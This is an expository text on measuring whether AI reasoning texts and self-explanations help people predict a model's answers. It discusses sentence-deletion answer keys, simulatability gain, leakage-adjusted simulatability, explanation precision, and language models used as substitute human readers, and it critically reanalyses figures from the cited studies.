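### Taking the answer key from the model

When readers disagree about which step mattered and the text doesn't settle it, researchers can experiment on the model. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, did this with two models whose reasoning anyone can see and edit, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3. The models solved 15 school arithmetic problems, and the researchers then built the key as follows:

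1. They split the reasoning into sentences and picked one as the target.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and left all the others in place.
3. They had the model write the target sentence again from that point. They set the temperature to 0, which means that the model always takes the most probable next piece of text, so only the deletion could change the result.
4. Another model rated how similar the new sentence was to the original. If the rating was 2 or lower on a ten-point scale, the target depended on the deleted sentence. If it was 8 or higher, it didn't. The researchers left out the cases in between.

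In symbols, number the sentences in order. Let $T$ be the target as the model first wrote it, at position $n$, and let $T_{-i}$ be what the model writes there once the researchers have deleted sentence $i$. The target depends on sentence $i$ if

$$T_{-i} \not\approx T, \qquad i \le n-2,$$

where $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The condition $i \le n-2$ excludes the sentence directly before the target. If the researchers deleted that one, the model would simply write it again.

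One of their examples is about a man called James, who runs three sprints of 60 metres, three times a week. The problem asks for his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to say which of four earlier sentences the model needed in order to write it:

- A: an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
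- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a remark about first understanding the components

They also got a hint, the beginning of the sentence the model wrote after the deletion: "So first, maybe I should find ..."

The correct answer is C, although most readers would surely choose B, the only option that contains the 60 metres. Without B, the model still wrote that each sprint is 60 metres, presumably because the problem gives the distance. But without C, the remark about going step by step, it started to say what it should find first instead.

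Levy and colleagues gave 50 questions like this to 80 people with at least a bachelor's degree. On average they got 29.3% right, when guessing would give 25%. Their average score was about 6% after correcting for guessing. The best participant got 48% right. Accuracy did not vary reliably with people's background in science or technology, their familiarity with AI reasoning, or the time they spent on a question.

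On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, so they weren't choosing at random. Levy and colleagues report that these majority choices were right 42% of the time in their abstract and 40% in the text. The correct figure is presumably 40%, or ten out of 25, because 42% of 25 isn't a whole number. The most popular choices across all the questions were also right 40% of the time. Random choices would do that well on 50 questions less than 2% of the time, so the participants' shared interpretation had some value, though it was wrong more often than right.

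### Does a changed sentence show reliance?

The model may, however, have written the same things in a different order. After the deletion in the sprint example, it could have written a sentence about what to find first, then included the 60 metres, and reached the same total of 540. Step C would then have affected when the model included the distance but not how it solved the problem. Levy and colleagues don't report whether any final answers changed.

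Some of their published questions fit this objection. In one, a saleswoman sells vacuum cleaners at three houses, and the target sentence introduces a variable for the number she started with. When the researchers deleted an earlier restatement of the sales, the model began to restate them in place of the target, putting back what was missing. Levy and colleagues excluded the sentence directly before the target because of this effect, but here the deleted sentence was further back, so the effect counted as dependence. Most participants got this question right, but the hint repeated much of the deleted sentence, so they could have found the answer by matching words.

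In another question, about a dance class, the original target divided 16 by 4. The replacement began to work out 25% of 16 as a decimal, which is the same calculation.

Other questions don't fit so well. In one problem, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. When the researchers deleted the sentence "Seattle has 20 sheep", the model no longer went straight to multiplying 4 by 20, so it relied on that sentence in the ordinary sense. The most popular choice was a sentence saying that Charleston has four times as many sheep, which the multiplication also needs. That choice was wrong according to the answer key, probably because the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing. Deleting one sentence at a time misses the model's reliance on any fact that appears in two places. The sprint question has the same flaw.

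In the strangest example, about buying glasses, the model works out a total of $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" When the researchers deleted "Okay, let's see" from the beginning, the model stated the total at that point instead of questioning it. Reordering doesn't obviously explain this, and no ordinary reader would have guessed it. But the model already had its total, so the check may have had no effect on the answer.

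The objection therefore narrows the result but doesn't overturn it. Participants were told to find the sentence whose absence would change the target, and they were bad at that. This doesn't show that they misunderstood how the model got to 540 metres, or that they misunderstood the text, since nobody tested them on the text. If the answer key had been based on what the text says, B would have been a good answer to the sprint question.

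Researchers could test whether a sentence mattered for the answer by deleting it, letting the model continue to the end and seeing whether the answer changes. With these problems, they would probably find very few sentences that mattered, because both models solved every problem correctly and may not need most of their reasoning for sums this easy. They would find more with harder problems. But Levy and colleagues chose easy ones so that participants could follow the reasoning, and many ordinary users couldn't follow a hard proof well enough to answer questions about it.

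Scores also differed between models. Participants got 37.8% of the DeepSeek-R1 questions right but only 20.9% of the Qwen-3 questions, which is below chance. Corrected for guessing, the scores are about 17% and −5%. All 80 people answered the same 50 questions, so part of this gap could come from which sentences happened to be in the test. If the gap does reflect the models, a result from one model is weak evidence about another.

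Outside researchers can't use the method on the main commercial assistants, because it requires deleting sentences from the raw reasoning, which the companies withhold. Deleting a sentence from the summary that users see wouldn't show which steps mattered, because the model didn't write its answer from the summary.

The method has a simpler problem with the power bank example. The assistant wrote "No" before it mentioned fires, so deleting the sentence about fires can't change the "No". An answer key based on the model's behaviour would therefore count that sentence as having no influence on the verdict. But a key based on the text would count it as the reason for the verdict, and a traveller who gives that answer has understood what the assistant told her.

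## Asking users to predict the assistant's next answers

A researcher can use an assistant's actual answers as the answer key, without editing its reasoning. She asks the user to predict how the assistant will answer another question, puts that question to the assistant, and compares the prediction with the answer. This works with any assistant that accepts typed questions, including commercial ones that don't show their raw reasoning. It also tests whether the traveller can predict what the assistant will tell her about her laptop, which may matter more to her than the details of an argument.

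### The two phases of a prediction test

Forward simulation, the Doshi-Velez and Kim task in which people predict an output from the input and its explanation, is too easy with most assistants. Anyone who reads that the crew can't reach a fire in the hold can guess that the assistant said no to packing the power bank in a suitcase. Researchers therefore explain one answer and test people on another, using a follow-up question. The usual procedure has two phases:

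1. The user sees the original question, the assistant's bare answer and a follow-up question. These could be "Can a power bank go in a checked suitcase?", "No" and "Can a laptop go in a checked suitcase?" She predicts the assistant's answer to the follow-up.
2. She sees all of this again, now with the explanation, and makes a new prediction.

The researcher marks both predictions against what the assistant actually answers, so if it wrongly forbids laptops, "no" is the correct prediction.

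The assistant gets the follow-up as a separate question, without the earlier exchange. A real traveller would more likely ask about her laptop in the same conversation, where the first answer is part of the model's input and may influence the second. The test could therefore mark her wrong for predicting an answer she would have received in that conversation.

### Simulatability gain

The difference between the two phases is the simulatability gain:

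$$\text{gain} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$$

Here Acc is the share of correct predictions with or without the explanation. A gain of ten percentage points is more impressive if people started at 80% than if they started at 50%, because they had less room to improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible:

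$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

They use language models as the predictors, but the formula works equally well for people. It has the same form as the "share learned" in a quiz, with the first phase in place of the control group. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% gives a score of 0.2, and a rise from 80% to 90% gives 0.5. A score of 1 means people predicted every answer correctly with the explanation, 0 means the explanation made no difference overall, and a negative score means people predicted worse with it.

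The normalized gain becomes unstable when people already predict well. Someone who gets 48 of 50 predictions right without the explanation and 49 with it has a normalized gain of 0.5 from one more correct prediction.

### An early test with classifiers

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran what they describe as the first experiments to isolate the effect of explanations on people's predictions. They used one kind of classifier that labelled excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics.

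In the test with follow-ups, participants saw up to 32 inputs, each with its true label, the classifier's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, then predicted it again after seeing an explanation of the original output. For example, the classifier had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. The edit changed "sucks" to "bothers", among other things, but kept "funny" and "moment". LIME, an explanation method that gives each word a weight, showed that these two words had pushed the classifier towards "positive". The output should therefore stay the same, and it did. With an explanation from LIME or one other method, five of six predictions were right, up from three before the explanation.

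Such successes were not typical. People started at about 63% accuracy in this test. A "prototype" method, which shows a similar case from the classifier's training data, raised accuracy by 9.5 points (95% confidence interval about ±8.6 points). The rises with the other four methods, 2.5 to 7.4 points, could have been chance. When Hase and Bansal pooled these results with a forward test and split them by type of data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points for income data but only 1.0 point for film reviews.

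Even the two clear results need some caution. Hase and Bansal estimated 20 changes, for five methods grouped once by data and once by test, and chance alone would make about one of them look significant. Seeing each question a second time may also have helped people, though Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations because nothing else on the screen changed between the phases. A control group that predicted twice without explanations would measure this effect.

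Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings did not predict who would be right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Explanations that combined several methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve participants' predictions.

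Separate algorithms produced all of these explanations by analysing the classifier or comparing cases, so none were self-explanations. For research on assistants, the study's design is therefore more useful than its numerical results.

### Precision and generality

A model's answers can contradict its own written explanations. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, explaining that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answered that pork belly is not hard to find.

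Chen and colleagues measure how often this happens. They collect follow-up questions for an explanation and have people judge whether the original question, answer and explanation together imply an answer to each one. They discard the follow-ups for which nothing is implied. Call the remaining set $C^*$. For a follow-up $x'$ in that set, let $h(x')$ be the answer the reader infers and $o(x')$ the answer the model gives. Precision is the share that match:

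$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o(x')]$$

The term in bold is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Generality is about how varied the follow-ups in $C^*$ are. If $\alpha$ measures how similar two questions are, for instance by the words they share, then

$$\text{generality} = 1 - \text{average of } \alpha(x', x'') \text{ over all pairs in } C^*.$$

"Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it has more varied implications. A general explanation can still be imprecise. For example, the argument about fires in the hold seems to rule out packing laptops, cameras and electric toothbrushes in a suitcase, but it would have low precision if the assistant allowed all of them.

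Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer. Language models generated ten follow-ups for each explanation, and three crowd workers judged each follow-up. To qualify, workers had to answer at least nine of 11 exam questions correctly. They had to follow the model's reasoning even when it was wrong. For example, if a model's explanation stated that omnivores can use chopsticks, workers were supposed to infer that the model would also answer that pigs can use them.

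Even with these rules, workers disagreed about what an explanation implied. One explanation compared the lifespans of monkeys and humans. Some workers thought this was enough to predict the answer to "Can turtles outlive sharks?", because the model would presumably compare lifespans again. Others thought it implied nothing about turtles.

Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, depending on whether the model explained itself before or after answering. Roughly one inference in five was wrong, compared with half for random guessing. To check the measure, Chen and colleagues also made a model argue for the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

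An ordinary user with an explanation would not necessarily predict 80% of an assistant's answers. The models that wrote the follow-up questions had instructions to choose ones whose answers they could confidently guess. The workers could also set a question aside if the explanation didn't imply an answer, and they did so for about four in ten. They always had the explanation, so nobody knows how many of the answers people could have predicted without it.

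People also rated how plausible each explanation was, based on its factual accuracy and logic. Among four explanations for the same question, the more plausible ones were hardly any more precise, with an average correlation of about +0.02. Careless ratings can't fully explain this weak correlation, because two people rating the same explanation's plausibility agreed much more closely (about +0.38). Measuring precision from perhaps six follow-ups per explanation also adds noise, which would weaken any correlation, but the noise would have to be extreme to reduce a strong one to 0.02. Generality had no relation to precision either.

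### Twenty-eight people predicting GPT-4

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that studies with human predictors are hard to scale. Few use the full two-phase protocol with a model's own explanations. Hong and Roth (2026) did so with 28 volunteers in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* and also ran a larger experiment with language models as judges.

The volunteers were students, from bachelor's to doctoral level, and most of them used language models often. They saw yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, each with the answer given by a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. For each follow-up, they rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could work out the robot's answer. They then had to predict yes or no, even if they had no idea, and write a sentence or so on how they had decided. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation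 of its original answer.

Accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, and average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The normalized gain is

$$\frac{0.634 - 0.614}{1 - 0.614} = \frac{0.020}{0.386} \approx 0.05,$$

so the explanations accounted for about a twentieth of the improvement that was possible.

Whether they helped at all is uncertain. The results cover 700 predictions in each phase. If these were all independent, the 95% interval for the difference would be

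$$0.020 \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.614 \times 0.386}{700} + \frac{0.634 \times 0.366}{700}} \approx 0.020 \pm 0.051,$$

or from about 3 points worse to 7 points better.

This calculation treats the two phases as separate samples. The instructions suggest that the same person made both predictions about each follow-up. If so, a paired analysis would be better, but its result depends on how many predictions changed. The rise amounts to about 14 more correct predictions. If 32 predictions went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, the paired interval would just exclude zero. If those counts were 77 and 63, it would run from about −1.3 to +5.3 points. Hong and Roth report the accuracy of each phase but not these counts.

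Clustering would probably widen the interval again. Each volunteer made about 25 predictions per phase, and all 700 were about follow-ups to the same 50 original questions. If an explanation misleads people about one follow-up, it may well mislead them about the next, so these 700 predictions contain less information than 700 independent ones. Hase and Bansal allowed for this in their study by repeatedly drawing random samples of both people and questions from their data and checking how much the result varied.

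Hong and Roth's human data are compatible with a small benefit from self-explanations, but also with none. The data are too weak to support the claim in the abstract that self-explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy" for people as well as model judges, or the claim of "measurable accuracy gains" in the conclusion. Elsewhere, Hong and Roth are more careful, calling the improvement modest and uneven and acknowledging that a sample this small can miss small effects.

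Confidence rose much more, by over a quarter of the scale's range. People felt far better able to predict GPT-4's answers after reading its explanations, but their predictions were right only slightly more often, if at all.

### Predicting well for the wrong reasons

A user can also predict an assistant's answers correctly without understanding its explanation, for example by reading the answer off the explanation, which makes forward simulation very easy. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. It is hard to avoid, because even explanations written by people revealed the answer about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another. Hase and colleagues don't consider such explanations bad, but they want to know what the explanations contribute besides the answer.

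They do this by collecting three predictions for each item: one from the input alone, one from the explanation alone, and one from both. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the item counts as leaking. The score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), is the gain over the input alone, calculated separately for leaking and non-leaking items and then averaged:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

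Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak. The explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 95% on those items and lower it from 60% to 55% on the other 20. The ordinary gain is 19 points, but LAS weights the two groups equally, so it is (25 − 5) / 2, or 10. This adjustment can change the conclusion. In one of the systems that Hase and colleagues tested, a language model acting as the reader predicted 93.7% of outputs correctly with the explanations, yet LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead it. The drawback of equal weighting is that if 97% of explanations leak, the remaining 3% determine half of the score.

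Leakage affects ratings too. Hase and colleagues had crowd workers rate explanations for quality from 1 to 5, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation revealed the answer.

Follow-up questions remove most of this problem, since the explanation is about a different answer from the one the user has to predict. The problem can partly return if the explanation also covers the follow-up question. If the assistant adds that laptops can go in a suitcase when they are off, the traveller can predict its answer about her laptop just by finding that sentence, so the question becomes a test of recall.

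People can also predict answers from what they know about the world. In Chen and colleagues' study, the models got 75.9% of the original StrategyQA questions right on average. If they did equally well on the follow-ups, someone who knew every true answer could predict about 76% of the models' answers without reading any explanations. The first phase captures the effect of this knowledge, so it doesn't count towards the gain, but it leaves little room for predictions to improve.

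Hase and Bansal dealt with this in their forward test by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs, so that someone who always predicted the true answer would match the model only half the time. Doing the same for an assistant that is seldom wrong would mean searching for its mistakes, and users would then practise on examples where it is wrong far more often than in normal use.

The first phase doesn't control for what people learn about the subject from the explanation. A traveller who learns that the crew can't reach the hold knows more about aircraft, so would better predict the answers of any assistant that knows the same thing. There are signs of this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), which used a language model as the predictor. Step-by-step reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24 points and of other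 models' answers by 18. A study with people could check for this by giving some of them a different model's explanation.

The easiest method is to predict that the assistant will give the same answer again, which works whenever a follow-up leaves the answer unchanged. Hong and Roth's instructions even listed "same conditions, same answer" among the typical patterns their volunteers might use. Hase and Bansal made this method useless by choosing edits that each had an even chance of changing the classifier's output.

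### How the choice of follow-up questions changes the result

Hong and Roth compared seven types of follow-up. For three of them, language models simply wrote a related question. The other four were particular kinds of edit:

- changing an assumption, as in asking whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace bowling pins if they had the right size, shape and weight
- adding context, such as the fact that the animal someone wants as a pet is a large wild tiger
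- replacing a key term, so that a cheetah has to outrun a sports car instead of a car
- changing a quantity, so that "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"

The table shows how the volunteers did on each type and roughly how well someone would have done by always repeating the original answer. This estimate is based on how often answers stayed the same across the full set of questions, not just the ones the volunteers saw.

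| Type of follow-up | Repeating the original answer | Volunteers without explanation | Volunteers with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% | −0.05 |
| Written by GPT-4 | 48% | 46% | 47% | 0.02 |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 48% | 58% | 58% | 0.00 |
| Changed assumption | 47% | 36% | 40% | 0.06 |
| Added context | 65% | 76% | 82% | 0.25 |
| Replaced term | 60% | 76% | 80% | 0.17 |
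| Changed quantity | 60% | 82% | 84% | 0.11 |

The type of question affected accuracy far more than the explanation did. Accuracy in the first phase ranged from 36% to 82% across question types, while the explanation never changed it by more than six points. People did best on the three types where repeating the original answer also works best. On questions that changed an assumption, they did worse than a coin toss, presumably because they misjudged how often GPT-4 would take the new assumption into account.

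The normalized gain that Hong and Roth measured varied with the type of follow-up question. It was 0.25 for follow-ups with added context, five times their overall figure, while for the questions that GPT-3.5 wrote, people's predictions were slightly worse with explanations. But each type had only 100 predictions per phase, so the intervals around the changes are at least ten points either way, and the gains don't reliably differ between types.

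The volunteers' comments on their predictions suggest why explanations help with some questions but not others. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one volunteer read that a national programme provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible pupils, and inferred that few pupils in the US are guaranteed lunch at school. When a follow-up was almost the same as the original question, people had often predicted correctly already, and the explanation only confirmed their guess.

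Explanations were less useful when the follow-up changed a condition they didn't cover. GPT-4 had explained that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align". The follow-up changed the conditions, and the volunteer couldn't tell whether the answer would change too. Some explanations turned correct predictions into wrong ones. After reading a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, one volunteer concluded that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous, but the comparison didn't decide its answer. Hong and Roth chose these examples to illustrate their results and didn't count how often each situation arose.

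Follow-ups can also be unrealistic. Hase and Bansal used software to replace words, which produced sentences that no reviewer would write, such as "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events." They kept these sentences because a classifier has to label any input, but an assistant's users would rarely type anything like them.

Mayne and colleagues warn against follow-up questions that are too different from the original. In an example they take from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird can't balance a scale with a pea on it because the bird weighs two grams and the pea one. The follow-up asks whether a pea could balance a dollar bill. To predict the answer, a person has to know the weight the model would assign to a dollar bill, which the explanation doesn't mention. At the other extreme, a follow-up that changes only one detail doesn't show whether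 the person understood how several considerations combine. Mayne and colleagues therefore used real cases from existing datasets that differed from the original in at most two features.

No such dataset exists for most of what people ask an assistant. Chen and colleagues recommend that a model's developers and users decide which follow-ups matter to them. For a travel assistant, these would be the questions travellers actually ask after one about power banks, although many wouldn't have a yes-or-no answer. The assistant would also get few of these questions wrong, and its answer would perhaps differ from the original on only a few. The researcher should then report, alongside the users' accuracy, what they would have scored by always giving the true answer and what they would have scored by always repeating the original one.

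## Using language models in place of human readers

Detecting a small gain requires many participants. Suppose explanations really raise prediction accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4%, the change Hong and Roth saw among their 28 volunteers. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain, a researcher would need about 9,200 independent predictions in each phase, or about 370 volunteers making 25 predictions each. Many researchers therefore have a language model make the predictions instead, a method called automated simulatability.

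Language models are much cheaper than human readers. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) spent about $7 to compare ways of explaining text classifiers in 24,560 experimental settings in *ConSim*, with GPT-4o-mini as the main reader. They don't claim that such readers replace studies with real people, only that they give an approximation and a reason to invest in a human study.

### What a substitute has to get right

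A model that predicts an assistant's answers well may still be a poor stand-in for the traveller who wrongly expected a "no" about her laptop. A good stand-in would make the same mistake, then correct it after reading an explanation that would have corrected her. A model that already knows the airline rules predicts the laptop answer correctly before reading the explanation, so the explanation looks useless even if it would have helped her.

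Knowing too much is a recognised problem with simulated participants. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), which is about piloting experiments on them, cites work by Aher and colleagues that found a "hyper-accuracy distortion", in which simulated people answer more accurately than real ones. Telling the model to answer as a lay person may not fix this. In another experiment the paper cites, different models responded quite differently to the same description of a person, and only one reproduced the expected result that the framing of a question sways economists less than lay people.

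A substitute can be inaccurate and still put explanations in the right order. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers that still show which of two rooms is warmer. Let $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$ be people's average scores with explanations $i$ and $j$, and let $\varepsilon_i$ and $\varepsilon_j$ be the amounts by which the model's scores differ from them. The model is sure to preserve the order if

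$$|\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_j| < |\mu_i - \mu_j|.$$

A language model's error cancels out when comparing scores with and without the explanation if the error is the same in both conditions. If the errors differ by more than the gap between the human scores, the model may reverse the order of the conditions or exaggerate a gap in the right direction. For example, when the explanation raises human scores by two points, the model's error must change by less than two points between conditions to guarantee the correct order.

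Kenny and colleagues tested 14 models on adaptations of five human studies, and the models' rankings of explanations mostly showed some agreement with the human rankings. But in a study where 70 healthcare professionals used explanations to improve a classifier, and their results differed little between explanations, only five models reliably agreed with the human ranking.

Follow-up questions are a further concern because many of them make a small change in wording, such as a different quantity, that greatly changes the meaning. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, made changes of this kind to questions and found that models and people reacted differently. This was true even of a model trained specifically on data from psychology experiments.

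### Two model judges and 28 volunteers

Besides the volunteers, Hong and Roth used two language models as judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo (the weaker) and GPT-4.1 (the stronger). The judges predicted the answers of three models, given either step-by-step reasoning that came before the answer or a justification written after it. On average, step-by-step reasoning raised the weaker judge's accuracy by 30.2 percentage points and the stronger judge's by 14.9. Justifications raised accuracy slightly more, by 31.5 and 15.6 points. The volunteers' accuracy rose by 2.0 points.

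Much of this difference comes from the scoring. Unlike the volunteers, a judge could mark an answer as impossible to infer instead of predicting it, and Hong and Roth counted that as wrong. The table shows the stronger judge's results when it was given GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning, averaged over the seven types of follow-up. The last row is a rough estimate of its score if it had tossed a coin whenever it declined to predict.

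| GPT-4.1 as judge | Without explanation | With explanation | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it attempted | 64% | 81% | +17 |
| Right, out of those attempted | 84% | 86% | +2 |
| Right, out of all questions | 54% | 70% | +16 |
| Right, with coin tosses for the rest | 72% | 79% | +7 |

The explanations mostly made the judge willing to answer. Its predictions were barely more accurate when it did. With coin tosses, the gain of 16 points shrinks to about seven, and the same adjustment reduces the weaker judge's gain from 30 points to about 13. Seven points is at the edge of what the volunteers' data allow, so the stronger judge and the volunteers may differ much less than the published averages suggest. (A few other rows in Hong and Roth's results can't be right, because the judge's accuracy is higher than the share of questions it attempted. The rows behind this table are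 consistent to within about a point.)

The judges also didn't err where the volunteers erred. Hong and Roth report that the judge's yes-or-no predictions matched people's 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them. Their breakdown by question type shows that these figures belong to the weaker judge; for the stronger one, the average is about 57% in both phases. Two predictors who are right with probabilities $a$ and $b$, and whose mistakes are unrelated, agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

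$$ab + (1-a)(1-b).$$

With accuracies of 0.614 for the volunteers and 0.84 for a judge, this gives an agreement rate of 0.58. So agreement of about 60% is roughly what we would expect from a judge that shared none of the volunteers' misunderstandings. The calculation is approximate, because the judges' accuracy comes from a larger set of questions, and Hong and Roth don't report how often two volunteers agreed with each other. But it doesn't support the idea that the judge reads as people do.

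The gains also came on different types of question. The volunteers improved most on follow-ups that added context, by six points, while the stronger judge improved by one, because it already got 82% of them right without GPT-4's reasoning. On the questions that GPT-3.5 wrote, the judge gained about 20 points and the volunteers lost two. The human figures for single question types are very noisy, so this mismatch is only suggestive.

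### Simulators that solve the task themselves

In ConSim, a language model called the simulator predicts the labels that a classifier gives to texts, such as a person's profession based on a short biography. The simulator reads a description of the task and may then see some biographies with the classifier's labels before predicting the labels of others. The explanations are "concepts", which are lists of words that stand for patterns inside the classifier. The simulator sees them only before the prediction stage, so it can't copy a label from an explanation of the text it is labeling.

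*Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, by Poché and mostly new colleagues, reports a replication with different classifiers and a different simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B. The methods ranked in broadly the same order, with the best concept methods again beating no explanation and the same two methods near the bottom. But when the simulator could see the real label names, its scores with and without explanations overlapped heavily. The gains were similarly small for explanations that weighted individual words and for written reasons. A separate model wrote those reasons, so they weren't self-explanations. Two other simulators gave similar results, but a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, reversed the pattern.

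The replication team suspect that the simulators mostly ignore the classifier and label the texts themselves. As in Hase and Bansal's forward test, half of the outputs to predict were wrong, so always giving the true label would score only 0.5. Yet simulators that saw only the task description and the names of the labels scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even if such a simulator matched every one of the classifier's correct labels, it must also have matched at least 40% of its errors, since

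$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7.$$

It did this without seeing any of the classifier's outputs. Presumably, language models often misclassify the same biographies. People may not make the same mistakes, so a simulator can predict a model better than they can for reasons unrelated to the explanations.

The content of the explanations made little difference to the simulator's scores. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as signs that someone was not a dentist. The simulator's average score was 0.712 with either method. Explicitly telling the simulator to imitate the classifier, even when it disagreed with the classifier, generally lowered its scores.

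These results don't rule out that the simulators sometimes use explanations, as the replication team acknowledge. The gains were clearest with emotion labels that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can rely less on its own judgement.

### Hiding the labels

ConSim already included a remedy for this shortcut, which is to replace labels like "surgeon" and "dentist" with "Class_0" and "Class_1". The simulator then has to work out what each label means from the examples and explanations, because it can't pick the right one just by reading the biography.

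But an explanation can then score well simply by revealing what the labels mean. The replication team showed this by adding a deliberately empty method called classes-as-concepts, whose explanation for Class_0 is the word "surgeon". That word doesn't help predict when the classifier will mistake a physician for a surgeon, but it reveals which profession Class_0 is, so the simulator can go back to labelling the biographies itself. The empty method scored higher than every real one. Removing the label names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because "scalpel" would reveal the profession almost as well.

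This resembles the leakage that Hase and colleagues adjusted for, but here the explanation leaks the meaning of the labels rather than the answer to one question.

The team recommend including many of the classifier's errors and always testing a method that leaks the labels. They also recommend using several simulators, preferably capable ones, reporting each one's results separately, and running enough repetitions to calculate effect sizes and perform significance tests. The tasks should be new or difficult enough that a simulator can't solve them from its training alone.

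The advice to prefer capable simulators works for comparing explanation methods but not for choosing a stand-in for users, because a more capable model will usually know even more that the traveller doesn't. The team's own simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering, so larger models might use explanations better, or need them even less.

Giving models a new task also has a drawback, because they are then no longer doing the same task as the people. One of the studies that Kenny and colleagues adapted had taught people to judge blood alcohol levels. The standard formula was probably in the models' training data, so Kenny and colleagues removed that advantage by giving the models invented data with names like "x1" and "x2".

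### Comparing kinds of explanation

Using language models as readers makes it easy to compare many forms of explanation on the same questions, as Hong and Roth did in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. In their study, GPT-5-mini predicted how three small open models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about Wikipedia passages, and DeepSeek-R1 repeated the test for one of them, a Llama model.

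Some explanations were self-explanations. Others came from an attribution method, which changes parts of the passage to find which ones most affect the answer. A fixed template then put the result into words, as in "The model mainly relies on the sentence …". The table shows the gain, in percentage points, in the share of predictions that exactly matched the Llama model's answer.

| Explanation of the Llama model's answer | GPT-5-mini as reader | DeepSeek-R1 as reader |
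|---|---|---|
| Its step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.9 | 3.9 |
| Its justification after answering | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −0.1 |

Both language models gained most from step-by-step reasoning and almost nothing from the fluent rewrite. But one gained 17 points from the quoted sentence and the other only four. After reading it, the two made exactly the same prediction only 29% of the time. If two language models differ this much, we can't use either one to estimate how much a person would gain.

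The large gains may also arise because the explanation gives the predictor information from the passage that it otherwise lacks. Hong and Roth say the predictor sees the passage, but the prompts they print contain only the questions, the model's first answer and the explanation. One of their examples suggests that the predictor did not see the passage. GPT-5-mini first predicted that the target model would say the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded in 1890. The target model's reasoning then showed that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, and GPT-5-mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. A reader with the passage would be unlikely to predict 1890.

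If the predictor didn't have the passage, any explanation that quoted it supplied facts about the subject as well as evidence about the model. Even a randomly chosen sentence raised accuracy by 4.5 points. The most influential sentence raised it much more, so the choice of sentence mattered, but a reader who had the source document open might gain far less from seeing it. Hong and Roth leave open how closely a model's predictions match the way people process explanations.

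### What model readers are good for

Researchers can use language models to screen follow-up questions before recruiting volunteers. The models can flag questions whose answers are already in the explanation, and questions whose answers several models predict correctly without it. Researchers should require the models to answer every question, as people must, and should keep a random sample of the questions the screen would reject. A screen based on GPT-4.1 would probably have removed many of the added-context questions as too easy, although Hong and Roth's volunteers gained most on those questions.

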